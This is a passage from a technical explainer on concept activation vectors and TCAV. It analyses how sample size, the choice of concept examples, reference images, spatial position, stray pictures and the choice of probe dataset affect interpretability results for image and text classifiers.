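With very small sets, even a single activation can separate the concept pictures from the references by accident. Suppose an activation is unrelated to the concept and takes a different value for each picture. With 5 concept pictures and 5 references, the chance that all the concept pictures rank above all the references, or all below, is 2 in 252. The weather model of Kim, Choi and colleagues has 22,680 activations per rainfall area, so about 180 of them would separate the two groups perfectly by luck. With 10 of each, the expected number drops to 0.25, and with 30 of each it is practically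 zero. Even then, combinations of activations can still fit any labels.

A small set also limits the directions the CAV can take. With the usual penalty on squared weights, the fitted CAV is a weighted sum of the training pictures' activations, so a CAV trained on 60 pictures can point only in directions that combine those 60 activations. If many of the striped pictures happen to have white backgrounds, nothing in the training data makes the classifier favor stripes over whiteness. Such coincidences are common in a set of 30 pictures.

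Accuracy on unseen pictures is a better check, but it uses up examples too. Kim and colleagues hold out a test set one third the size of the training set, so 60 pictures would be split into 45 for training and 15 for testing. If the classifier gets 12 of the 15 right, its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52%, which is hardly better than guessing, to 96%. Thirty concept pictures may therefore be enough to fit a useful CAV but too few to show that it is useful.

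### Why no single number holds

How many examples a steady CAV takes depends on how much the concept pictures differ from one another, compared with how far they lie from the references. Let $D^2$ be the squared distance between the mean activations of the concept pool and the reference pool. With plenty of references, and variance spread over many dimensions, two CAVs from independent concept sets of size M have an expected cosine similarity of roughly

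$$c \approx \frac{D^2}{D^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)/M}$$

Solving for M gives

$$M \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{D^2} \cdot \frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number of examples a concept needs depends on how spread out the concept pictures are relative to their distance from the references, and on how much agreement the analyst wants.

| Spread relative to distance | M for a similarity of 0.75 | M for 0.90 | M for 0.95 |
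|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 30 | 90 | 190 |
| 50 | 150 | 450 | 950 |

A uniform texture photographed close up may belong near the top of the table, while a concept such as "celebration", which covers birthday cakes, fireworks and football crowds, probably belongs further down. Thirty pictures are more than enough in the first row, barely enough in the second and far too few in the third. The spread and the distance also change from layer to layer, so a concept can belong in different rows within a single network.

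An analyst can estimate the row from a first batch of pictures. The squared length of a difference-of-means CAV overstates $D^2$ by the CAV's variance, which must be subtracted. Suppose a CAV from 30 striped pictures and 3,000 references has a squared length of 0.14, and the traces are 1.2 for the striped pictures and 1 for the references. Then $D^2$ is about 0.14 − 1.2/30 − 1/3,000 = 0.10, and the ratio of the striped pictures' trace to $D^2$ is 12. A similarity of 0.9 would require about 108 striped pictures. This estimate is rough, but it is better than a number from a paper on another network.

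Wenkmann and Garreau's fits illustrate how much these requirements differ in practice. The fits concern references rather than concept examples, but the same kind of spread and distance affects both. For the difference of means at the input layer of the income classifier, the variance of the CAV with N references followed 6.05/N + 0.0306 for "female" and 8.44/N + 0.209 for "male". Reducing it to 0.3 would take about 23 references for "female" and 93 for "male". At the first hidden layer, where the curve for "male" was 9.19/N + 0.105, about 47 would be enough, though a variance of 0.3 may not be comparable between layers. The penalty on the weights and the scaling of the activations also changed the variance in their tests. They advise analysts to recalculate the numbers for each architecture, layer and implementation.

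Even when the CAV is steady, the number of examples the score needs also depends on the class. The borderline photograph from the previous section gets the wrong sign from about 29% of sets of 30 striped pictures. Getting the sign right 98% of the time would take around 420 pictures per set, or only 17 if the photograph's average sensitivity were 0.5 instead of 0.1. The same 30 striped pictures could therefore give a dependable score for zebras but an unreliable one for, say, tigers.

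When real examples run out, an analyst can generate more. De Santis and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 200 pictures for each of several concepts, such as "pews" and "arches", and then removed the faulty ones by hand. This makes a large M easier to obtain. More pictures reduce the random error in the CAV, but they don't correct any difference between how the generator typically depicts a pew and what the analyst means by "pew".

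## Which images or texts should stand for a concept?

Many different concept sets can represent the same concept. Pfau and colleagues illustrate this with the concept red. An analyst testing whether a model relies on red can collect patches of plain colour, or photographs of red things such as fire engines and tomatoes. A photograph of a fire engine also shows wheels, a ladder and a street, so the CAVs trained on the two sets could differ even with thousands of images in each.

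Both sets are valid, but patches test whether colour alone changes the model's output, while red objects test whether colour matters as it appears in real photographs. In their ImageNet experiments, Pfau and colleagues followed the TCAV paper in using colour patches with random noise added. In their other experiments, they took the concept pictures from the model's own validation set, which they consider the easiest source in practice.

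### Picking examples from a dataset

Pfau and colleagues represent "red" with the 100 validation images that have the strongest red channel. If "strongest" means the highest raw red value, white images would rank as high as red ones, because a white pixel has a value of 255 for red, green and blue, while a pure red pixel has 255 for red and 0 for the other two. Subtracting the average of the green and blue values from the red value avoids this.

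Pfau and colleagues also require class balance. If an analyst contrasts red with green, blue and yellow, every colour must have the same number of pictures from each class. Suppose 60 of the 100 red pictures show fire engines and 60 of the 100 green ones show frogs. The CAV for red then points from frogs towards fire engines as well as from green towards red, and any class of large vehicle would probably get a high score. If each colour instead has ten cars, ten shirts and ten balloons, class no longer helps separate the colours.

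The 100 reddest pictures overall will tend to come from a few classes, which works against this requirement. The analyst would have to take the reddest pictures within each class instead, and leave out classes that are never red.

The same choice arises with tables, even for a concept that a single column defines, such as "female" in the census data of Wenkmann and Garreau. Women may also differ from the average row in other columns, such as working hours. Suppose a model uses only sex and hours, and the women's average minus the references' average is 0.67 for sex and −0.2 for hours. If the gradient of the high-income logit is 0.1 for sex and 1 for hours, the sensitivity is 0.067 − 0.2 = −0.133. If every row has this gradient, every row's sensitivity is negative, so the TCAV score for "female" is 0.

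The analyst could instead copy each row, set the sex column to "female" in one copy and "male" in the other, and contrast the two groups of copies. Both groups then have the same hours, so the hours cancel, the sensitivity is 0.1, and the score is 1. The first set of examples includes everything that goes along with being a woman in the data, whereas the copies isolate the sex column. An audit for discrimination might well need both.

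Edited pairs are harder to make for images, but Pfau and colleagues had them for two test datasets. In one they changed the contrast of tissue images, and in the other they replaced the texture of garments. They measured how well a single direction could reproduce the change in activations between the two versions of an image. They report 37% to 84% for contrast, depending on the layer, and 24% to 44% for textures. These percentages need some caution, because the formula printed in the paper measures the part of the change that the direction fails to reproduce. They interpret the results to mean that a texture shifts the activations differently from one garment to the next, and that no choice of examples would give a CAV that fits them all.

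### Does a quiet null distribution mean a good set?

When several sets of examples are available for a concept, Pfau and colleagues recommend the one whose null scores (the scores of vectors trained on shuffled labels) vary least. The p-value is the share of null scores at least as far from neutral as the score for the true labels. If the null scores stay close to neutral, a real concept needs a less extreme score to reach significance, so the analyst should miss fewer concepts that matter.

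This rule doesn't use the score for the true labels, so an analyst who follows it can't pick the set that gives the answer they like best.

A permutation test also doesn't show which concept a set of examples represents. Suppose an analyst has 60 photographs of fabric, 30 striped and 30 dotted, with half of each kind on a white table and half on a dark one. The analyst could label the photographs by pattern or by table. Shuffling discards the labels, so both labelings have exactly the same null distribution, even though one CAV separates stripes from dots and the other separates white tables from dark ones.

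Low variance doesn't guarantee fewer missed concepts either, because the real score also changes with the set. Suppose 95% of the shuffled TCAV scores lie within 0.40 of neutral (0.5) for red objects and within 0.20 for colour patches, so a rule that favours low variance would choose the patches. If the real scores are 0.95 for the objects and 0.65 for the patches, the objects pass the test (0.45 is more than 0.40) and the patches fail (0.15 is less than 0.20).

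Null scores also tend to stay close to neutral when the shuffled vectors are nearly perpendicular to the gradients of the class. That can happen because the pictures differ mostly in ways that have little effect on the model's output for the class, which is not a good reason to choose them. Since each class has its own gradients, the rule could also select one set of striped pictures for zebras and another for tigers, and the two scores would then no longer be for the same concept.

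Pfau and colleagues mention a second criterion, the accuracy of the classifier behind the CAV. This one does use the labels, but Nicolson and colleagues found a case where it would have misled the analyst. They studied a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using 70 images per concept from a collection labelled by dermatologists. Accuracy was only 50–65% when they compared images of the clinical concepts with random skin images. It rose to 60–75% when they used comparison images labelled "absent", meaning that the feature was missing.

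The more accurate CAVs were harder to interpret. "Regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should be opposites, but their CAVs had a cosine similarity of 0.11, while the "regular" CAV had a similarity of zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both CAVs used the same "absent" images as references. Both concept sets differ from those images in showing blood vessels, so both CAVs probably reflect the presence of vessels more than their regularity. Contrasting regular with irregular vessels directly would remove this shared component.

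Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version of the clinical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked reasonable. The scores were similar with both kinds of reference and consistent across many layers, and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

### The references complete the definition

Random references also affect what a concept's CAV represents. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which each image contains four shapes with controlled colours and textures. They found that CAVs for different colours had negative cosine similarities, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not green" and "not blue". They attributed this to how the model represents mutually exclusive colours, but the random references alone could produce the same pattern.

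Suppose there are k equally common colours, and each moves the activations in its own direction $e_i$, with all these directions perpendicular and equally long. The references contain every colour in equal shares, so the difference of means for colour i is

$$v_i = e_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

and the cosine similarity of two colours' CAVs is

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This gives a similarity of −0.5 for the three colours in the simple version of Elements and −0.2 for the six in the standard version. Nicolson and colleagues did observe weaker negative similarities in the version with more colours. So a CAV for red can point away from green even if the model represents the two colours independently, and a class that responds only to green could get a low score for red.

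### What else the examples have in common

A CAV points towards whatever the concept pictures share and the references lack, whether or not that matches the concept's label. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector and found that pinstripes ranked highest, which they suggest is linked to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. They also sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, and the top three all showed women wearing neckties. They propose sorting pictures this way to find biases in the concept examples.

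Sorting takes little effort, but any vector, even a random one, puts some pictures at the top. If a tenth of the striped pictures are pinstripes, a random ranking has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting with three of them. If half are, the chance is about 1 in 8. The analyst therefore needs to know how common pinstripes are in the whole collection.

A striking ranking also doesn't show where the association comes from. The photographs of CEOs may be full of suits, or the network may respond to executives and suits with the same activations. A second concept set of CEOs in T-shirts would help separate these explanations, because any remaining association with suits would have to come from the network.

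Pictures of a scene or object usually also show its surroundings. Among the ImageNet concepts that Nicolson and colleagues compared, those closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge examples show a hedge beside a path or road, which would explain why "hedge" is on this list. For "anemone", Nicolson and colleagues collected pictures from ImageNet's "anemone fish" class. Unless the fish are missing from those pictures, a CAV trained on them would partly point towards the class itself, so it would be a poor way to find out whether the model uses anemones to recognise anemone fish.

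Elements allows a more controlled test, because the correct answer is known. One of its classes is "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. When colours and shapes were independent, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. Nicolson and colleagues then trained a second model on a version in which triangles were the only red shapes, and "red" also had a high score for the class. This model recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red.

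Nicolson and colleagues attribute the misleading score to the association between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle", but the concept set very likely contributed too. Their example pictures contain only combinations that occur in the dataset, so in this version every picture for "red" must have shown red triangles. Because the model and the examples changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Pictures of red circles could separate them, but the second model's training data contained none, and using examples unlike the training data raises a separate problem.

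### Where the concept sits in the picture

Concept examples may all show the concept in the same position, which is easy to overlook. When an analyst flattens a convolutional layer, each position in the grid has its own weights in the CAV, so if the stripes are always on the left of the example images, the classifier can learn "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues tested this by building concept sets with a fixed position. In Elements they placed the striped shapes only in the left or only in the right half. In ImageNet pictures, where they couldn't move the objects, they greyed out either the middle or the edges. They then measured how much weight each CAV gave to each position:

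$$S_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{h,w,d}^2}$$

Here h and w are the row and column in the grid, and the sum runs over the channels. At positions where this "spatial norm" is close to zero, the gradients hardly affect the concept sensitivity.

The norms matched the position of the concept in the examples. They were high on the left for "red left", and even on average for ordinary sets, where the concept appeared all over the picture. Single CAVs for "striped" were uneven in ways that depended on their references, but this averaged out over the runs. More runs won't average out a position that the concept pictures share, because every run uses the same pictures.

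Position also affected the TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues trained a model with classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "striped" and "striped left" both scored high, while "striped right" often didn't differ significantly from random CAVs. An analyst whose striped examples were all on the right might conclude that the model ignores stripes. Position mattered in some ordinary photographs too. For classes such as "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above the random baseline in one version (middle or edges) and below it in the other. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens. A transformer, which has no convolutional grid, also gave different scores for left and right, but the differences were much smaller than in a ResNet-50.

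In the melanoma study, the problem probably came from a concept the researchers had labelled by hand. "Dark borders" meant any image with blacked-out rectangles, but the CAV gave most weight to the top of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the examples horizontally and vertically, then retrained the CAV. Accuracy rose and more layers gave significant scores, but the weights stayed nearly as lopsided, which suggests that the network itself responds differently to borders at the top.

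Flipping concept images makes sense for borders, rulers and textures, which can appear anywhere, but less sense for "sky", which is nearly always at the top, or for lettering, which becomes mirror writing. De Santis and colleagues average each channel over all positions, which prevents the CAV from having separate weights for left and right. It also means that TCAV can't test a concept such as "stripes on the left".

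### Stray pictures and shared backgrounds

Images collected from a search engine usually include some that don't show the concept. How much harm these do depends on what they have in common.

Let $\mu_+$ be the mean activation of the concept pool and $\mu_-$ that of the reference pool, and write $d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ for the difference. If the analyst replaces a share p of the concept set with pictures that resemble the references, the expected difference of means becomes

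$$\mathbb{E}[v] = (1-p)\,\mu_+ + p\,\mu_- - \mu_- = (1-p)\,d$$

Stray pictures shorten the CAV but don't change its expected direction. TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so the length doesn't affect the score. The limit of penalised logistic regression with normally distributed references, given in an earlier section, shrinks by the same factor. Strays also lower the signal-to-noise ratio, so if a fraction $p$ of the pictures are strays, the analyst needs about $1/(1-p)^2$ times as many pictures for an equally steady CAV, or 1.6 times as many if a fifth are strays.

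A shared background behaves differently. Suppose a share q of the concept pictures and a share r of the references have a grassy background, which adds a vector b to their activations. With d now standing for the difference without any grass, the expected CAV is

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = d + (q - r)\,b$$

Unless b happens to be parallel to d, this turns the CAV, and more pictures from the same source won't turn it back.

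Even a small turn in the CAV can change the score. Let d and b be perpendicular and equally long, with q = 0.2 and r = 0. The CAV then turns by about 11 degrees and has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the clean one. Suppose that for every photograph in the class, stripes slightly lower the logit (a sensitivity of −0.05 along d) and grass raises it (a sensitivity of 0.5 along b). The combined sensitivity is −0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the score rises from 0 to 1. If the same fifth of the set had been random strays instead, the sensitivity would be 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.04 and the score would stay at 0.

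The analyst doesn't have to remove the grass from the striped pictures, because the grass term in the formula vanishes if grass is equally common among the references. Class balance applies the same idea to the object's class instead of the background.

Kim and colleagues instead removed the unwanted content. They had trained networks on captioned pictures, some with the wrong caption, and wanted a CAV for the caption alone. They kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels, so the pictures no longer showed a cab or a cucumber. The resulting scores agreed well with how the networks performed on pictures without captions. But the shuffled pixels are also a background that the concept examples share, and their effect cancels only if the reference images contain them too.

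De Santis and colleagues tested how stray images affect a concept's attribution by adding random images to their sets for "striped" and "steeple". They started once from the full sets and once from only 30 examples. A few random images made little difference. In the worst case, with 30 random images added to 30 examples, the attribution rose slightly. They conclude that their results remain meaningful even when there are as many random images as real examples.

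If half the concept examples are random images, the derivation predicts a CAV half as long in the same expected direction. The experiment is consistent with this but couldn't have detected the shorter length, because the method divides the CAV by its largest entry. The method also rescales the map of where the concept appears, using an upper bound that depends on how strongly the concept examples match the CAV. Random images among the examples lower that bound, so more of a test picture counts as a match. De Santis and colleagues give this as one reason for the rise, along with background noise. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the CAV changed direction.

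This is reassuring if a concept set contains a few irrelevant pictures, though the test measured attributions rather than TCAV scores and covered only two concepts at one layer of one network. It doesn't show that 30 photographs from the same website would be safe to use, because the added images were random and shared no background that could change the CAV's direction.

### Words, sentences and reviews

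Texts raise the same problem, but it is harder to see. The adjective lists that Wenkmann and Garreau use for their film-review classifier are quick to make, and almost anyone can check that "superb" is positive. But the random references come from the training data, so they are film reviews. An adjective list differs from a review in length and grammar as well as tone, and it doesn't mention films.

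How strongly these differences affect the CAV depends partly on how the analyst turns a text into a list of numbers. BERT, the language model behind one of the classifiers, computes activations for every token (a word or part of a word). To compare texts of different lengths, the analyst can pad the short ones with filler or average the activations over the tokens. With padding, many of the numbers for an adjective list come from the filler, and the classifier that produces the CAV can separate the concept set from the reviews by length alone. Averaging helps, but each token's activations also depend on the surrounding text, so traces of length and grammar remain.

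The neutral adjectives can control for this. In the table below, tone contributes 0.5 to the sensitivity of the "positive review" output for positive adjectives, −0.5 for negative ones and nothing for neutral ones. The list form contributes the same amount to all three, either 0.3 or −0.6.

| Concept set | Against reviews, form adds 0.3 | Against reviews, form adds −0.6 | Against neutral adjectives |
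|---|---|---|---|
| Positive adjectives | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Neutral adjectives | 0.3 | −0.6 | – |
| Negative adjectives | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

If every review has these sensitivities, the neutral adjectives get a score of 1 in the first case, which should make the analyst suspicious. In the second case, the positive adjectives get a score of 0 even though a positive tone raises the output. Contrasting positive with neutral adjectives removes the effect of form in both cases, provided the lists are equally long and their words about equally common.

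Single words leave out much of what makes a review positive. "Superb" appears in "a superb cast wasted on a dreadful script" and in "far from superb", and we may learn little about how the model processes either phrase from a CAV built on a word list. Full sentences are closer to the classifier's usual input, and they can express concepts that no adjective covers, such as sarcasm or disappointed expectations.

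However, sentences also have topics. If most of the positive examples praise the acting and most of the references describe the plot, the CAV points partly from plot to acting. This problem is more serious for a model that moderates online comments. Suppose an analyst collects hostile comments about migrants to represent "hostility" and uses random comments as references. The CAV would also encode the topic of migration, so a high score for the class "abusive" could mean either that the model reacts to hostility or that it flags any mention of migrants, and these call for very different repairs.

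Matched sentence pairs keep the topic and length nearly constant. The analyst writes "The acting was superb" for the concept set and "The acting was adequate" for the references, then does the same for the plot, the music and the ending. For the moderation model, the analyst pairs each hostile comment about migrants with a neutral one of similar length on the same subject. The pairs should cover many topics and sentence patterns, because a set built from one template shows the concept only in that template. Writing pairs takes far more work than listing adjectives, so it is sensible to start with a word list contrasted with neutral words and use sentence pairs for the conclusions that matter.

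## Do two probe datasets give the same explanation?

If an analyst takes both the concept pictures and the references from one labelled collection, the people who assembled it make many of the choices discussed so far. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the collection matters by explaining one model twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). The model is a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained on Places365, which contains photographs sorted into 365 scene classes such as "bedroom" and "corn field". They split each probe dataset at random, using 60% of the images to learn the explanations, 20% to tune settings and 20% to test.

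Ramaswamy and colleagues compared explanations from two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, for the CAVs that TCAV uses and for two other kinds of explanation. One, which they call the baseline, explains a scene class as a weighted sum of concept labels, such as "bed" and "lamp" for a bedroom. The other is NetDissect, Bau and colleagues' network dissection method, which gives single neurons a concept label. Ramaswamy and colleagues found large differences between the two datasets in every case, and concluded that an explanation holds only for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. Their evidence on TCAV is about the CAVs themselves, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change.

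### Thirty-two pairs of CAVs

For the TCAV comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the 32 concepts with a base rate above 1% in the two datasets combined. For each concept, they trained one CAV per dataset on the 512 activations of the network's penultimate layer, using logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. The table shows five concepts they picked at random and the averages for all 32.

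| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs | AUC on ADE20k | AUC on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| Box | 0.086 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Pole | 0.059 | 89.0% | 79.3% |
| Bag | 0.006 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Rock | −0.024 | 92.6% | 82.8% |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.087 | 92.0% | 88.1% |

The five happen to include the highest cosine similarity of the 32 (ceiling) and the lowest (rock). A cosine similarity of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, so the typical pair of CAVs is nearly perpendicular, even though each CAV picks out its concept well on its own dataset.

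The text of the paper gives the average similarity as 0.078, not 0.087. It probably reports the median, since the 32 values listed in the supplement of Ramaswamy and colleagues have a median of 0.078 and a mean of 0.0875. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

In the full list, some well-learned concepts also have similarities near zero, so poorly learned concepts don't explain the low average. "Table" has an AUC of over 93% on both datasets and a similarity of 0.06. For "sofa", the AUCs are 95.9% and 91.2%, and the similarity is −0.009.

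Still, the CAVs from ADE20k and Pascal are weakly similar for many concepts. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine similarity with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. By chance, fewer than one of the 32 pairs should exceed 0.088, which is two standard deviations, but 14 do, and only three are negative.

### Would two halves of one dataset agree?

A low similarity could come from a real difference between the datasets or from random error in the CAVs. To tell these apart, we would need to know how similar two CAVs for "sofa" are when both come from ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report this.

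Let $r_A$ be the expected cosine similarity of two CAVs from independent samples of ADE20k images, each as large as the one they used, and $r_P$ the same for Pascal. Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_P$ for the CAVs that unlimited images from each source would give. If the random errors are independent, then roughly

$$\cos(v_A, v_P) \approx \cos(\mu_A, \mu_P)\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_P}$$

If $r_A$ is 0.9 and $r_P$ is 0.8, an observed similarity of 0.087 implies a similarity of about 0.10 without random error, so the datasets really give different directions. But if both are 0.1, the same observation implies a similarity of about 0.87, and most of the apparent disagreement is noise.

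A rough calculation for "chair" suggests that noise isn't the whole story. Chairs appear in 16.7% of ADE20k and 13.5% of Pascal, which leaves about 1,980 and 820 training pictures. Suppose the 512 activations are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance $\sigma^2$. If D is the distance between the means of the pictures with and without chairs, the best possible AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

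Both CAVs achieved an AUC of about 90%, which gives $D^2/\sigma^2 \approx 3.3$ and makes the total variance, $512\sigma^2$, about 156 times $D^2$. With so many training pictures, random error would lower the cosine similarity of two difference-of-means CAVs only to about 0.87, but the reported value for "chair" is 0.034. For a concept present in 1% of each dataset, random error would lower the similarity to about 0.35, still well above the average that Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

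However, they fitted classifiers, which can be far noisier than a difference of means when some activations vary much less than others. With normally distributed activations and no penalty, logistic regression roughly divides each activation's mean difference by its variance, which magnifies errors in activations that hardly vary. For example, one activation might have variance 1 and average 2 higher in chair pictures, while 40 others have variance 0.01 and are unrelated to chairs. The analyst has 100 chair pictures and plenty of references.

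| Way of computing the CAV | Cosine similarity of two CAVs from the same pool | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.999 | 92% |
| Classifier without a penalty | 0.09 | 91% |

Two CAVs can therefore have good AUCs and a similarity near 0.09 even when both sets of images come from the same pool. A penalty that adds 0.1 to every variance would raise the similarity to about 0.91. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a penalty, but they chose its strength by the AUC on validation images, and in this example the noise hardly affects the AUC. If the chosen strength differed between the datasets, that alone could also make the two CAVs point in different directions.

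CAVs from classifiers may align more closely with the difference of means in real activations than in these. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares such CAVs with "pattern" CAVs, which point along the difference of means when the label is yes-or-no, and finds a surprisingly high average cosine similarity between the two. If that also held for the scene classifier, the calculation for "chair" would be the better guide, and most of the disagreement would be real.

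Splitting each dataset into halves would give a direct answer, though a slightly pessimistic one, since each half has fewer pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that each linear model took less than two minutes to fit on an ordinary processor, so the 128 fits needed for 32 concepts, two datasets and two halves would take just over four hours at most.

Another missing test is to run the ADE20k CAV for "sofa" on Pascal's test images. If its AUC stayed high, both CAVs would be usable sofa detectors that rely on different activations. If it fell towards 50%, the ADE20k CAV would depend on something that appears with sofas only in ADE20k.

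### From vectors to scores

Analysts usually use TCAV to get a score for a concept and a class. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat the CAV itself as the explanation and don't compare TCAV scores, so they don't show that using Pascal as the probe dataset would have changed an analyst's conclusion about any scene class.

Their choice of the penultimate layer would also make the scores very coarse. Only a linear step follows that layer, so a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 for a class. It scores 1 for class $k$ if $w_k \cdot v > 0$, where $w_k$ holds the last layer's weights for the class and $v$ is the CAV. The two datasets therefore agree on a concept and a class whenever both CAVs give that product the same sign, which makes them easy to compare. Checking all 11,680 pairs of 32 concepts and 365 classes takes only the CAVs and the last layer's weights.

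If opposite signs occur with probability θ/π, the two CAVs would disagree in about 47% of cases, but this rule assumes that class weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The weights for "bedroom" may well lie on the same side of both CAVs for "curtain". Two CAVs with a cosine similarity of 0.087 can both have a similarity as high as 0.74 with the weights of one class, and both then give a TCAV score of 1.

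In the melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues, new references altered the CAVs, but the TCAV scores stayed similar. That was a milder change than moving from ADE20k to Pascal, because the concept pictures stayed the same. When Nicolson and colleagues changed the concept's position, some scores did cross the random baseline, so moving from ADE20k to Pascal could plausibly leave the scores similar or push some across the baseline.

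### Scene classes and single neurons

For the other two methods, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the finished explanations. Their baseline is a logistic regression that uses only an image's concept labels to match the model's predicted scene class. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

The most important concepts for a hockey arena are "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, and "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. (The paper's introduction has "skateboard" instead of "scoreboard", presumably by mistake.) For a corn field, they are "field", "plant", "sky" and "streetlight" with ADE20k, and "tire", "sky", "dog", "water" and "signboard" with Pascal. Of the ten scene classes compared, eight have exactly one concept in both lists and two have none.

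Some of these differences are only in vocabulary. For the hardware store, one list has "shelf" and the other has "shelves". An explanation also can't include a concept that its dataset doesn't label.

Others may come from a shortage of examples. If the model spread its choices evenly over the 365 classes, it would label only about 28 Pascal images as hockey arenas, 17 of them in the training set. The actual number is probably lower, since hockey arenas are an uncommon subject. A regression on so few images can easily pick up "road" by accident. The penalty adds to the instability because it tends to keep one of several concepts that occur together and drop the rest. As with the CAVs, a second sample from Pascal might have produced a different list. Even so, an analyst who had only Pascal would have gotten an explanation of hockey arenas that makes little sense.

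NetDissect compares the area of an image where a neuron is strongly active with the area that people have labelled as, say, "horse". The score is the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either, counted over the whole dataset. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. In the model's penultimate layer, 123 neurons passed this threshold on both datasets.

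| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Score | Label from Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | 0.072 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tv | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their main text that 60 of the 123 neurons, just under half, received very different labels. In their supplement they report 69, or 56%, and list all 69 neurons, so the higher figure is better documented. Both figures depend on their judgement of which labels are similar. They count "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but count "water" and "boat" as a conflict, as well as "car" and "bus".

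A neuron can also respond to two unrelated things, in which case both labels might be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested for this by scoring each of the 69 neurons on both of its labels in both datasets. Only seven neurons scored above 0.04 for both labels in the same dataset. One of them, neuron 383, scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain" on ADE20k, so a slightly different set of images could have reversed its label. Because there were so few such cases, they conclude that neurons with several meanings don't explain the conflicts.

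But the check may miss responses to both concepts in 25 of the 69 neurons. Their Pascal label is "bus", "tv monitor", "airplane" or "train", and the score for that label on ADE20k is exactly zero every time. ADE20k appears to use other names, such as "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". If the check used the label "train" on a dataset that has only "railroad train", the score would be zero however strongly the neuron responded to trains. Pascal can still reveal that such a neuron responds to both concepts, but only if Pascal has enough examples of the ADE20k label. Neuron 502, labelled "washer" using ADE20k and "train" using Pascal, might respond to both.

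### Base rates and image content

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets have different distributions, and first point to base rates. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal but 0.5% of ADE20k, which fits with the Pascal explanation of corn fields including "dog".

This reason is convincing for the baseline because, under the penalty, a concept stays in the explanation only if it improves predictions enough over the whole dataset. A concept present in one image in 200 is unlikely to do that. In ADE20k, "dog" would need a far stronger link with corn fields to appear in the explanation.

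Base rates affect NetDissect even more directly. Take a neuron that is active on 0.5% of all pixels in each dataset and covers 40% of the area of every dog, and let each dog fill a tenth of its picture. Dogs then make up 1.2% of Pascal's pixels and 0.05% of ADE20k's, and the scores are

$$\text{Pascal: } \frac{0.48}{0.5 + 1.2 - 0.48} \approx 0.39 \qquad \text{ADE20k: } \frac{0.02}{0.5 + 0.05 - 0.02} \approx 0.04$$

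The neuron's ADE20k score for "dog" is 0.038 before rounding, which is below the threshold. With that dataset, the neuron would get a different label or none, even though it responds to dogs the same way in both datasets.

For CAVs, base rates are a weaker explanation. Write π for the base rate of concept C and $a$ for an image's activations. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(C \mid a)}{P(\text{not } C \mid a)} = \log\frac{p(a \mid C)}{p(a \mid \text{not } C)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

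The base rate π appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on the activations. So if a linear classifier fits the data well, changing π changes its constant $b$ but not its weights, and the CAV stays the same. Having fewer dogs would make the CAV noisier and give the penalty more influence, but with enough pictures of the same kind, the direction would hardly change.

The reported similarities are consistent with this. The base rates for "chair" are close, yet its two CAVs have a cosine similarity of only 0.034. Ramaswamy and colleagues single out "floor" among the concepts with very different base rates, yet its similarity of 0.208 is the third highest. "Dog" isn't among the 32 concepts.

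Their second reason is that the pictures look different. Pascal images labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k shows whole bedrooms. Images labelled "tree farm" include people in Pascal but not in ADE20k. This evidence is informal, since it comes from looking at a few random images per scene.

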